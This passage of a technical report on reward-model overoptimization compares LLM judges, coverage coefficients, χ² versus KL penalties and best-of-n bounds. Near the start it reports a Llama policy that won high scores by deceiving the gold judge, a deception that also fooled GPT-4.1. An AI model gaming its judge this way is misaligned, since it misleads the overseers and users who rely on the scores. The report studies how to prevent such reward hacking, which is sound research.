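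Among non-reasoning judges, larger ones delayed the hacking and let the policy reach a higher peak score first, but none prevented it. The same pattern appeared in a smaller experiment with judges that compare two responses. A policy trained against a non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking, even though that judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs. The policy trained against a reasoning judge with 94.8% agreement scored well with the gold judge.

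Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with the 14B non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy, at weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the judge at every weight, although a large enough penalty must prevent this. They did not repeat the test with other judges or policies.

When the researchers read more than 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it consistently earned its high scores by deceiving the gold judge rather than serving the user. Until then, the reasoning judges with distillation had looked like a success. The gold judge was already instructed to look for manipulative responses and score them very low, and several rounds of stricter instructions did not solve the problem.

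The deception also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 judged the policy's responses against those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, although it started from a model with only 8 billion parameters. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 39.1%. The policies that started from the two Qwen models didn't do as well, so the result depends on the starting model as well as the judge.

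The gold standard in this study is itself a model, so the table shows that agreement between two models on ordinary responses failed to predict how they would differ after optimization. It doesn't measure human value. The only human judgment came from the researchers, who inspected the outputs and established that the high scores were undeserved, but didn't measure the loss. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to exploit. Still, the inspection matters more for this question than the table does, because it revealed the failure in the case that was the good one by every automatic measure.

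### Accuracy and the speed of training

Agreement can mislead in the other direction too. A judge may rank all responses correctly and still be a poor training signal, because its scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues study this through reward variance, the variance of the judge's score over the policy's outputs for a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the human one, is at least proportional to

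(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

when the policy follows the gradient of its expected score. If nearly all the responses a policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly moves.

In the three-response example, a judge that scored the poor, good and flawed responses at 0.500, 0.501 and 0.499 would agree with people on every pair. But its reward variance would be about 360,000 times smaller than the original judge's, and the lower bound on training time would be about 70 times higher. Rescaling the scores would fix this judge, but it would not help if the scores differed widely on responses the policy almost never gives and barely differed on the others.

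A further theorem shows that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good response and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, which is far simpler than a neural network.

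Experiments in a more realistic setting gave similar results. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on each of the five reward models described above, on the true reward, and on a version of the true reward with the same ranking but compressed scores. The compressed version ranked every pair correctly, but it improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of pairs correctly. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward.

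Across these runs, the increase in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to including the compressed reward, and Razin and colleagues say the relationship depends on which reward models are chosen. The "true" reward was again a model, ArmoRM.

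In the identity for human regret, the loss from slow training is part of the judge regret, and a theorem with a small ε rules it out. The counterexample concerns the judge's error on the trained policy's outputs, which still depends on accuracy. In the same experiments, imperfect reward models gave faster gains at first, but with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

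### What agreement does predict

The best evidence in favour of agreement rates comes from a test with human voters. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses from the starting model. The highest-scoring response was paired with another of random rank, and DPO used the first as the preferred response and the second as the rejected one. The researchers then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names, where users cast 12,190 votes in six days.

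Agreement with individual human preferences predicted the votes better than any other measure the researchers tried on the reward models beforehand. Their evaluations reached a correlation of 0.77 with the final scores. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models barely predicted the votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked them nearly as users did (a rank correlation of 0.95 on hard prompts) but matched only 56.6% of individual votes, and the policy it trained did no better than the starting model.

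The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers summarized each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker kinds of prompt, such as coding or mathematics, instead of its average accuracy. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit any weak area during training. The same reasoning applies in the counterexample, but to single responses instead of categories of prompts.

The correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures on the same nine models. Individual reward models also depart from the trend. One that matched 59.1% of votes on hard prompts trained a policy that scored 1200, while one that matched 62.4% trained a policy that scored 1176. Four of the nine policies finished slightly below the starting model's score of 1178, within the margin of error. The best scored 1216, which on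 the usual scale for such ratings means winning about 55% of comparisons with the starting model.

The optimization was also mild. The preferred responses came from the starting model itself, and DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy could not try new responses on the reward model. Frick and colleagues point out that methods such as PPO may cause more overoptimization. Their study shows that agreement helps in choosing a judge for this kind of training, but it doesn't measure how much human value a policy loses when it trains against that judge for longer.

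Studies that compare optimization methods also find that accuracy predicts results less well under strong optimization than under weak. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models with best-of-16. Accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results on seven other benchmarks, most of which check answers against a known solution rather than human preferences. With PPO, on 17 reward models, accuracy separated only the weakest from the rest. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, and some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they derived from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. Wen and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction, with a correlation between accuracy and regret of 0.75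 under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO.

Benchmark scores can predict results poorly even when optimization is weak, though. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between its ranking of reward models and their best-of-n results. The correlation was 0.09 for two older benchmarks adapted to the same purpose.

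Agreement should carry over when n is small because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely. If the judge and people disagree on a share η of the reference policy's outputs, they disagree on at most a share nη of the returned ones, whatever errors the judge makes. In the three-response example, this bound is 1.6% for best-of-16, and the human value is 0.787, close to its peak. But if a judge disagrees with people on 10% of outputs, nη reaches 1 at ten draws, and the bound gives no information from there on.

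## Coverage bounds: reweighting the judge's error to the optimized policy

The bound nη for best-of-n is a special case of a more general argument that also covers policies whose density ratios have no fixed limit. Anyone with access to both policies can calculate the density ratio of any output and use it to convert the judge's error on π_ref into its error on the optimized policy.

### The change of measure

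Write w(y) = π(y) / π_ref(y) for the density ratio of a response to a given prompt, and E_ref for an average over the reference policy's outputs. Multiplying and dividing by π_ref gives

E_π[e] = Σ π(y) · e(y) = Σ π_ref(y) · w(y) · e(y) = E_ref[w · e]

This step, called a change of measure, is exact as long as π never gives a response that π_ref cannot give. It also holds on average over prompts, because both policies answer the same prompts. We know w for each response but rarely know e, so we need a bound that separates the two.

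One way is to replace w by its largest value:

E_π[e] ≤ (largest w) × E_ref[|e|]

The other is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares:

E_π[e] ≤ √(E_ref[w²] · E_ref[e²])

The average of w² under π_ref equals the average of w under π, because one of the two factors of w turns π_ref into π. This is the coverage coefficient C(π). Write ε² for E_ref[e²], the judge's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs. (The shortfall in the training theorem, also called ε so far, is zero from here on.) Then

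E_π[e] ≤ √(C(π) · ε²)

The coverage coefficient C(π) is 1 when π and π_ref are identical and larger otherwise. Subtracting 1 gives the χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Some papers define the divergence as half this value.

In the three-response example, ε² and the mean absolute error are both 0.001. For best-of-n, the largest-ratio column uses n.

| Policy | C(π) | Judge's true mean error | Largest-ratio bound | Cauchy–Schwarz bound |
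|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, n = 9 | 2.04 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Best-of-n, n = 100 | 10.7 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| Judge-optimal | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both bounds are exact for the judge-optimal policy. At n = 9, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is five times too high, because nearly all of C(π) comes from the good response becoming twice as likely, and the judge's error on that response is zero.

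The largest-ratio bound does well in this example because the judge is either exactly right or completely wrong. A judge that is off by 0.1 on every response has a mean absolute error of 0.1 and a mean squared error of 0.01. For best-of-100, the largest-ratio bound is 10, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is at most 1 because C(π) cannot exceed the largest ratio. Both bounds are loose, since the true error is still 0.1.

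Part of that excess is easy to remove. Subtracting the average error before applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives a bound on how much the error changes:

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ √((C(π) − 1) · variance of e under π_ref)

A judge that is 0.1 too generous everywhere has zero variance, so the bound correctly gives no change.

A developer can estimate C(π) without human labels, but the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an optimized policy produces a certain response 1% of the time, but π_ref produces it only once in 100 million outputs. The density ratio for that response is a million, and C(π) is about 10,000. A developer who samples 50 outputs from the optimized policy has a 61% chance of missing that response and would then estimate C(π) at about 1.

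### What every algorithm can lose

Each of the two policies in the identity for human regret has its own coverage coefficient. If π̂ has no judge regret,

human regret ≤ √(C(π*) · ε²) + √(C(π̂) · ε²)

In the example, the comparator π* always gives the good response and has a coverage coefficient of 2, so its term is √0.002, or about 0.045. The judge-optimal policy's term is 1, so nearly all of the bound comes from the trained policy, which the developer can change.

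Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much better an algorithm could do. Their algorithms may draw responses from π_ref and see the judge's score and the reference probability of each, but they get no human ratings. For any such algorithm and any C* from 16 up to the highest coverage coefficient possible, some combination of judge, human reward and comparator with coverage of at most C* gives

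human regret ≥ ¼ √(C* · ε²)

A small change to the three-response example shows why. Suppose the good response is worth 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the judge gives the same scores in two possible worlds. The third response is worth 1 in the first world, matching the judge's score, and 0 in the second. The judge's mean squared error is at most 0.001 in both worlds, and no algorithm can distinguish them. An algorithm that gives the third response with probability p and the good one otherwise loses 0.5 × (1 − p) in the first world and 0.5 × p in the second. The larger of these losses is smallest at p = ½, where both equal 0.25, which is exactly ¼ √(1,000 × 0.001).

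More computation or a better optimizer can't lower this limit, because the missing information is about people. But the limit is far lower if the algorithm only has to match comparator policies that π_ref covers well, with a C* of 2 instead of 1,000.

### Best-of-n with the wrong judge

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound the human regret of best-of-n by

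C*/n + √(n · ε²)

The first term accounts for the chance that none of the n draws is as good as the comparator's response, and it falls as n grows. The second term comes from the change of measure, where the coverage coefficient is at most n because no density ratio exceeds n.

The second term grows without limit, and a matching lower bound shows that a better proof could not remove this growth. Suppose all the judge's errors fall on responses with a total probability of 1/n, each error has size √(n · ε²), and the judge scores these responses highest. The mean squared error is then exactly ε², and best-of-n returns one of the misjudged responses at least 63% of the time.

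Balancing the two terms gives an n of about (C*/ε)^(2/3) and a regret of about (C* · ε²)^(1/3). In the example, this n is about 16, not far from the true optimum of 9. But the cube root is worse than the square root in the general lower bound, and Huang and colleagues prove that for any n, best-of-n has regret of order ε^(2/3) in some cases with well-covered comparators. With ε² = 0.001, this is about 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for the best possible algorithm.

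Raising n helps a developer find good responses, but it also raises the limit on every density ratio. Best-of-n does reach the square-root rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if n is close to the comparator's largest density ratio rather than its average one. These two ratios are equal for a comparator that always gives the same response, as in the example, but they can differ greatly for one that makes some responses slightly more likely and a few much more likely.

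One way to address this is soft best-of-n, which smooths the choice by drawing n responses and picking one at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the judge's score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds soft best-of-n's human regret in terms of the coverage of the responses the judge scores highest, which is 1 divided by their total probability under π_ref. This bound stays finite as n grows, whereas √(n · ε²) does not. But for ordinary best-of-n, the bound uses the judge's largest error instead of its average error. As n goes to infinity in the three-response example, it is 1 × (√1,000 + √2), or about 33, while the worst-case bound from the triangle inequality, which uses the same largest error, is only 2.

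Smoothing is more useful than you would conclude from that number. With unlimited draws, soft best-of-n becomes the KL-regularized policy. In the example with β = 0.1, its human value therefore settles at 0.787, while that of ordinary best-of-n falls to zero. Aminian and colleagues also tested smoothing on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with an LLM judge as the true reward. When a weak reward model chose the responses, performance declined at large n, but smoothing reduced the decline.

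### A penalty on the coverage coefficient

The algorithm that matches the general lower bound changes the penalty in the usual training objective. Instead of the KL divergence, it penalizes the χ² divergence:

V_J(π) − β · ½(C(π) − 1)

The exact solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{(r_J(y) − λ)/β, 0}

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The density ratio now rises in proportion to the score instead of exponentially, and responses with scores below λ disappear. With scores between 0 and 1, no ratio exceeds 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 this limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

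A short calculation shows why this penalty suits the problem. Because π̂ maximizes the penalized objective, its judge regret against π* is at most (β/2)(C(π*) − C(π̂)). Adding the two Cauchy–Schwarz terms gives

human regret ≤ √(C(π*)ε²) + (β/2)C(π*) + [√(C(π̂)ε²) − (β/2)C(π̂)]

The expression in square brackets is at most ε²/(2β), however large C(π̂) is, because the penalty grows faster than the error it offsets. If β = √(ε²/C(π*)), the whole bound is 2√(C(π*)ε²), which depends on the comparator's coverage but not on the trained policy's.

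This is an example of pessimism, the principle of assuming the worst about whatever the data do not establish. Jin and colleagues needed an error limit Γ for every response, but the χ² penalty requires only the average ε². It penalizes the flawed response for being rare under π_ref, so nobody has to know in advance that the response is flawed.

The calculation gives β = 0.0224 in the three-response example. Here are the results, along with those for a KL penalty at the same β.

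| Policy | Probability of the flawed response | C(π) | Judge value | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ²-regularized, β = 0.0224 | 0.011 | 2.08 | 0.802 | 0.791 |
| KL-regularized, β = 0.0224 | 0.939 | 881 | 0.988 | 0.049 |
| Judge-optimal | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

The χ²-regularized policy has a human regret of 0.009, well within the bound of 0.089. But its judge regret is 0.198, so it does not satisfy a guarantee that the trained policy is within 0.01 of the judge's optimum. Coverage theory limits human regret by replacing the judge-optimal policy with one that the judge scores lower. The new theorem does not make the judge-optimal policy itself any safer.

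The table somewhat understates how well the KL penalty can do, because a larger β also fixes the problem. At β = 0.115, the KL-regularized policy has a human value of 0.788, almost as high as in the χ² row. In theory, the χ² penalty has an advantage in harder cases, where no single β works for the KL penalty. Adding a second prompt can create such a case. Suppose this prompt has two equally likely responses worth 0.6 and 0.5, which the judge scores correctly. A small β is best for this prompt, because a large one leaves the worse response too likely. If both prompts are equally common, the KL penalty loses about 0.020 on average at its best β, while the χ² penalty loses 0.004 at β = 0.0224.

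Huang and colleagues apply the χ² penalty without retraining the model. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws responses from π_ref, estimates λ from their scores, and then accepts each new draw with a probability proportional to its target density ratio. The number of draws required is roughly proportional to 1/β, whereas the KL penalty can require a number exponential in 1/β. For a fixed β, extra draws never take the algorithm below its guaranteed level.

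Their experiments used questions with known answers, so the true reward was correctness. Phi-3-Mini generated up to 8,192 responses per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9% at the best β tried. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong rewards favour best-of-n, because the best comparator's average and largest density ratios are then equal.

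### Covering one policy or all of them

These ideas come from research on offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of past decisions. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes all-policy coverage, which requires the data to cover every policy the algorithm might choose, from single-policy coverage, which requires the data to cover only the comparator. In the three-response example, the all-policy coefficient is 1,000 and the single-policy coefficient is 2.

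The selection problem that Jin and colleagues describe can arise even if the data contain the best action many times. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example in which the best action always pays 0.5, while many other actions pay 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Each of these other actions appears only a few times in the data. If one of them is tried once and happens to pay 1, it has the highest average. They prove that the expected loss can be nearly 0.3 at any dataset size of 500 or more, even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the data.

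Their remedy is again to subtract a penalty from each estimate. With 1,000 observations of 100 actions, the penalty is about 2.5 for the lucky action, which was tried once, and 0.08 for the best action, which was tried 900 times. This lowers the lucky action's score from 1 to about −1.5 and the best action's from 0.5 to 0.42. The expected loss is then at most of order √(C*/N), up to a logarithmic factor, where N is the number of observations and C* depends only on how well they cover the best action.

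*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* extends the single-policy guarantee to preference training. Its method, χPO, differs from DPO in one line. DPO represents the reward by the logarithm of the density ratio, and χPO adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. χPO's regret bound scales as √(C*/n) for n labelled pairs, times factors for the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies. The comparable bound for DPO contains the largest coverage coefficient of any allowed policy.

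The paper illustrates the difference with a safe response worth 0.5, which π_ref gives half the time, and two others, worth 1 and 0, which it gives with probability 1/(2n) each. There is a fair chance that neither of these two appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then rank them in the wrong order. With β near 1/√n, χPO still comes within about 1/√n of the safe response's value. For every β up to 1/(2 ln n), DPO has a loss that doesn't shrink with more data. A somewhat larger β would avoid that loss in this example. At β = 1/ln n and n = 10,000, DPO gives the safe response 98% of the time. The paper uses a more elaborate construction to show that DPO's loss can persist for every β.

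Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough when preferences can be circular. No algorithm can then guarantee a near-Nash policy from data that cover only that policy.

### The floor set by a fixed judge

More labels from the same judge do not reduce its disagreement with people, and the coverage bound magnifies that disagreement. For a reward model fitted to the judge's labels, with score r_M, the triangle inequality for root-mean-square errors gives

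√E_ref[(r_M − r_H)²] ≤ √E_ref[(r_M − r_J)²] + √E_ref[(r_J − r_H)²]

Only the first term on the right shrinks as labels accumulate. Multiplying the sum by √C* gives the scale of the regret bound. With more labels, this falls toward a floor of √(C* · ε²), where ε² is the judge's mean squared error against the human reward.

In the three-response example with C* = 2, suppose the first term is √(10/n) for n labels. The sum multiplied by √C* is then 0.186 at 1,000 labels, 0.059 at 100,000 and 0.046 at 10 million, and it never falls below 0.045, however many labels are used. If the root-mean-square error is 0.2, which is plausible for a judge of open-ended writing, this lower limit is 0.28 for the same comparator and would be 1 if C* were 25.

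This also affects the choice of β. The usual theory for χPO sets β in proportion to 1/√n, on the assumption that the error falls as labels accumulate. Suppose the reward model has already learned the judge's scores perfectly and a developer sets β to exactly 1/√n. With 2,000 labels, β is 0.0224, and the χ²-regularized policy gives the flawed response 1% of the time. With a million labels it does so 20% of the time, and with 25 million it always does. The extra labels accurately record the judge's scores but don't reduce the judge's error against human ratings, so a safe β has to be based on that error.

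Estimating ε² takes many human ratings when the coverage coefficient C(π) is large. If errors are at most 1 in size and the judge makes none on m responses sampled from π_ref, the 95% upper confidence bound on ε² is about 3/m. Bringing √(C(π) · ε²) down to 0.1 therefore takes about 300 × C(π) ratings, which is 600 when C(π) is 2 and 300,000 when it is 1,000. Noise in individual ratings loosens the bound. If ratings scatter around the human reward with a standard deviation of 0.2, even a perfect judge has a measured ε² of 0.04.

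### How fast the bound becomes empty

The KL divergence is the average of ln w over the policy's outputs, and ln C(π) is the logarithm of the average of w. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

C(π) ≥ exp(KL(π ‖ π_ref))

A policy 10 nats from the reference therefore has a coverage coefficient above 22,000. The table shows how accurate the judge must be on π_ref for the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to stay at or below 0.1 in the best case, where C(π) is as small as possible. The last column assumes that every error has size 1.

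| KL divergence (nats) | C(π) at least | Largest allowed root-mean-square error | Equivalent rate of complete errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.061 | 1 in 270 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.022 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.0082 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.00067 | 1 in 2.2 million |

A divergence of 10 nats from π_ref is not extreme for long responses, because divergence adds up over tokens. A policy that diverges by an average of 0.02 nats per token reaches 10 nats after 500 tokens.

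The coverage coefficient C(π) can be large even when the KL divergence is small. For example, if a response has a probability of one in 100 million under the reference policy and the optimized policy gives it 1% of the time, C(π) is about 10,000 but the KL divergence is only 0.13. Bounds based only on the KL divergence therefore need assumptions about how often the judge makes large errors.

### Tighter measures of coverage

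Much of the change that C(π) measures is unrelated to the judge's mistakes. If training teaches a model to open every answer with a greeting that π_ref uses once in a thousand answers, the coverage coefficient is at least 1,000, even if the greeting doesn't affect the judge's score.

One solution is to compare how often each size of error occurs, instead of how often each text does. The mean error depends only on those frequencies, and grouping responses can lower the coverage coefficient but never raise it. We can also leave out the responses the judge scores correctly, since they add nothing to E_ref[w · e]. For best-of-9 in the example, this reduces the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from 0.045 to the true value of 0.009. But it doesn't help with the judge-optimal policy, which produces only the flawed response. It also requires knowing how often each size of error occurs in the optimized policy's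 outputs, which is enough to calculate the mean error directly.

Features of the text, such as length or tone, are easier to observe. If the judge's error is a weighted sum of a few features, its mean under π is at most √(C_φ · ε²), where C_φ is the largest factor by which the mean square of any weighted sum of those features grows from π_ref to π. For example, if the error depends only on how far an answer's length is from normal, and the typical deviation doubles, C_φ is 4, even if the density ratios of whole texts run into the millions. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar coefficient based on the variation of features. It is never more than the largest density ratio and can be far smaller.

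The bound is reliable only if the assumption about the error is correct. An answer that cites a nonexistent source can have the same length, tone and structure as one that cites a real source. A feature-based measure would then show almost no shift between the two, although the judge's error goes from 0 to 1. Ruling this out requires checking that the features predict the judge's errors on the responses the optimized policy favours.

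In on-policy training, each round samples new responses from the current policy and collects comparisons of them, so coverage changes during training. Kim and colleagues show that if each round is large enough, the updated policy covers the target better than the previous one, which makes the next round more informative. For their simplified class of policies, the number of labels needed to reach an error of δ is proportional to ln(1/δ), compared with 1/δ² for any method that uses only pairs from the initial model. At δ = 0.01, these factors are about 5 and 10,000.

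The result assumes that comparisons follow the true preferences. If a judge makes the comparisons, training converges quickly to the judge's KL-regularized optimum, which in the three-response example with β = 0.02 is nearly worthless to people. People would have to label the new responses to get the benefit for the human reward.

Developers also may not know which distribution their data came from. χPO assumes that π_ref produced the responses in the preference data, but the popular UltraFeedback dataset contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption with an ensemble method called PEPO, which splits the data into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. After adjusting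 these policies to a common scale, PEPO gives each response roughly the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With finitely many prompts and responses and no restriction on the policy, this gives a guarantee that depends only on the comparator's coverage. In experiments with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, PEPO improved on DPO.

An ensemble detects errors through disagreement, and its members disagree where data are scarce. If one judge labelled all the parts of the data, then with enough data every member will learn the same preference for convincing but flawed answers. Barla and colleagues' method therefore addresses errors in learning the judge's preferences, but not errors in the preferences themselves. The χ² penalty works against both because it limits how much more likely any rare response can become, whatever the reason for its high score. For this to work, β must reflect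 the judge's measured disagreement with people.

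## KL bounds and the tail of the judge's error

A single rare response can make the coverage coefficient very large, and a sample can easily miss that response. Developers more often monitor the KL divergence, which is already in the training objective. Whether a small KL divergence keeps the judge's average error small depends on how quickly large errors become rare under π_ref.

### An inequality for any policy

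Choose a number λ > 0 and imagine a policy q that seeks out the judge's errors:

q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ · e(y)) / E_ref[exp(λe)]

This is the KL-regularized optimum for someone whose reward is the judge error itself. A KL divergence is never negative, so for any policy π

0 ≤ KL(π ‖ q) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · E_π[e] + ln E_ref[exp(λe)]

and therefore

E_π[e] ≤ (KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(λe)]) / λ

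This is the Donsker–Varadhan variational inequality. It holds for every λ, so we can use the λ that gives the smallest bound. That bound is the best possible given only the KL divergence and the distribution of errors under π_ref, because q attains it.

The new quantity is the average of exp(λe) under the reference policy, and rare large errors dominate it. In the three-response example with λ = 10, the average is about 23, and the flawed response contributes 22 of that. An estimate from 1,000 rated outputs has a 37% chance of missing the flawed response, in which case the estimate is exactly 1.

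### Sub-Gaussian and bounded errors

An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every λ, the average of exp(λ(e − E_ref[e])) under π_ref is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this limit exactly. Putting the limit into the variational inequality gives E_ref[e] + KL/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ:

E_π[e] ≤ E_ref[e] + σ√(2·KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same bound for rewards and a version for somewhat heavier tails, which adds a term proportional to the KL divergence.

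If the error always lies in an interval of width M, it is sub-Gaussian with σ = M/2, and the bound becomes

E_π[e] ≤ E_ref[e] + M√(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence, gives the same result. The width bound doesn't require knowing the tail, but it is very loose when errors are rare. In the three-response example, the error is 1 with probability 0.001 under π_ref and 0 otherwise. With a KL divergence of one nat, a policy can give the flawed response at most about 22% of the time, while the width bound allows 71%.

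| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | True mean error | Variational bound, best λ | Width bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, n = 9 | 0.68 | 0.009 | 0.163 | 0.586 |
| Best-of-n, n = 100 | 0.97 | 0.095 | 0.216 | 0.698 |
| Best-of-n, n = 1,000 | 3.96 | 0.632 | 0.666 | 1.409 |
| Judge-optimal | 6.91 | 1 | 1 | 1.859 |

At n = 9, nearly all of the divergence comes from giving the good response more often, but the variational bound must also hold for a policy with the same divergence that comes entirely from giving the flawed response more often. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound for the n = 9 policy is lower, at 0.045, because the coverage coefficient grows faster than the KL divergence when a rare response becomes common.

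The parameter σ is easy to confuse with the error's standard deviation, but it can be much larger. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.032, while the smallest valid σ is about 0.27. At a KL divergence of one nat, the correct σ gives a bound of 38%. Using the standard deviation instead would give a bound under 5%, which is wrong because some policies reach 22%.

Making the judge's errors rarer helps surprisingly little. If π_ref gave the flawed response once in a billion times instead of once in a thousand, a policy at a KL divergence of one nat could still give it 6% of the time, and σ would fall only from 0.27 to 0.16. The KL divergence needed to make a response common grows with the logarithm of its rarity, so making the judge's errors on π_ref a million times rarer reduces the possible damage by less than a factor of four.

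For best-of-n there is a simple limit on the divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose no two responses have the same score, and let u be the share of reference outputs that score below a given response. When each single response is very unlikely, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n·u^(n−1). The average of ln u over the selected responses is −1/n, which gives the formula ln n − (n−1)/n. Several papers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is an upper bound. Mroueh extended the proof to responses that share a score. In the three-response example, the upper bound at n = 9 is 1.31 nats, about twice the true value. If errors lie between 0 and 1, the width bound with this formula exceeds 1 from n = 20 on.

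### A guarantee for the KL penalty

The variational inequality also works in the other direction, for a comparator π* that the judge underrates. The identity for human regret then gives, for a policy with no judge regret,

human regret ≤ σ√(2·KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)) + σ√(2·KL(π* ‖ π_ref))

The average error under π_ref cancels. As with the χ² penalty, a suitable KL penalty can remove the trained policy's divergence from the bound. If π̂ maximizes V_J − β·KL, its judge regret is at most β times the comparator's KL divergence minus β times its own. The expression σ√(2·KL) − β·KL is never more than σ²/(2β), whatever the divergence. With β = σ/√(2·KL(π* ‖ π_ref)),

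human regret ≤ 2σ√(2·KL(π* ‖ π_ref))

If the judge's error is sub-Gaussian with known σ, an ordinary KL penalty limits human regret without limiting how far the policy moves. In the example, β = 0.23 and the bound is 0.63. The policy's actual regret is 0.04, so the choice of β is good even though the bound is loose. The corresponding bound for the χ² penalty is 0.089. That penalty requires only the mean squared error, which falls in proportion to how often errors occur, while σ hardly falls as errors become rarer.

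### The measured relation between KL and true reward

The square root of the KL divergence also appears in experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the data for other reward models, the proxies, and then scored the policies trained against them. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

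gain = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. In that setup, at a given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy's score but made no measurable difference to the gold reward, which depended on the divergence at which training stopped.

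Mroueh explains the initial growth. If a reward is sub-Gaussian under π_ref, no policy can gain more than σ√(2·KL), so a better algorithm can't exceed this rate. The same ceiling applies to the human reward. Mroueh also relates the proxy's gain to the true one. In this report's notation, for the KL-regularized policy,

human gain ≤ judge gain − β · ln(Z_J / Z_H) + E_ref[e]

where Z_J and Z_H are the averages of exp(r_J/β) and exp(r_H/β) under π_ref. The correction is large if the judge overrates what a policy optimized for people would produce, and Mroueh uses it to explain why the gold reward declines. However, the result limits the human gain only from above. In the three-response example with β = 0.02, it says that people gain at most 0.42, while they actually lose 0.48. A developer can use it to rule out a large benefit, but not to rule out harm.

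Later experiments extended the curve to other methods and to the amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. With win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold standard, the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons, M. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The gold gain is then at most

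σ√(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

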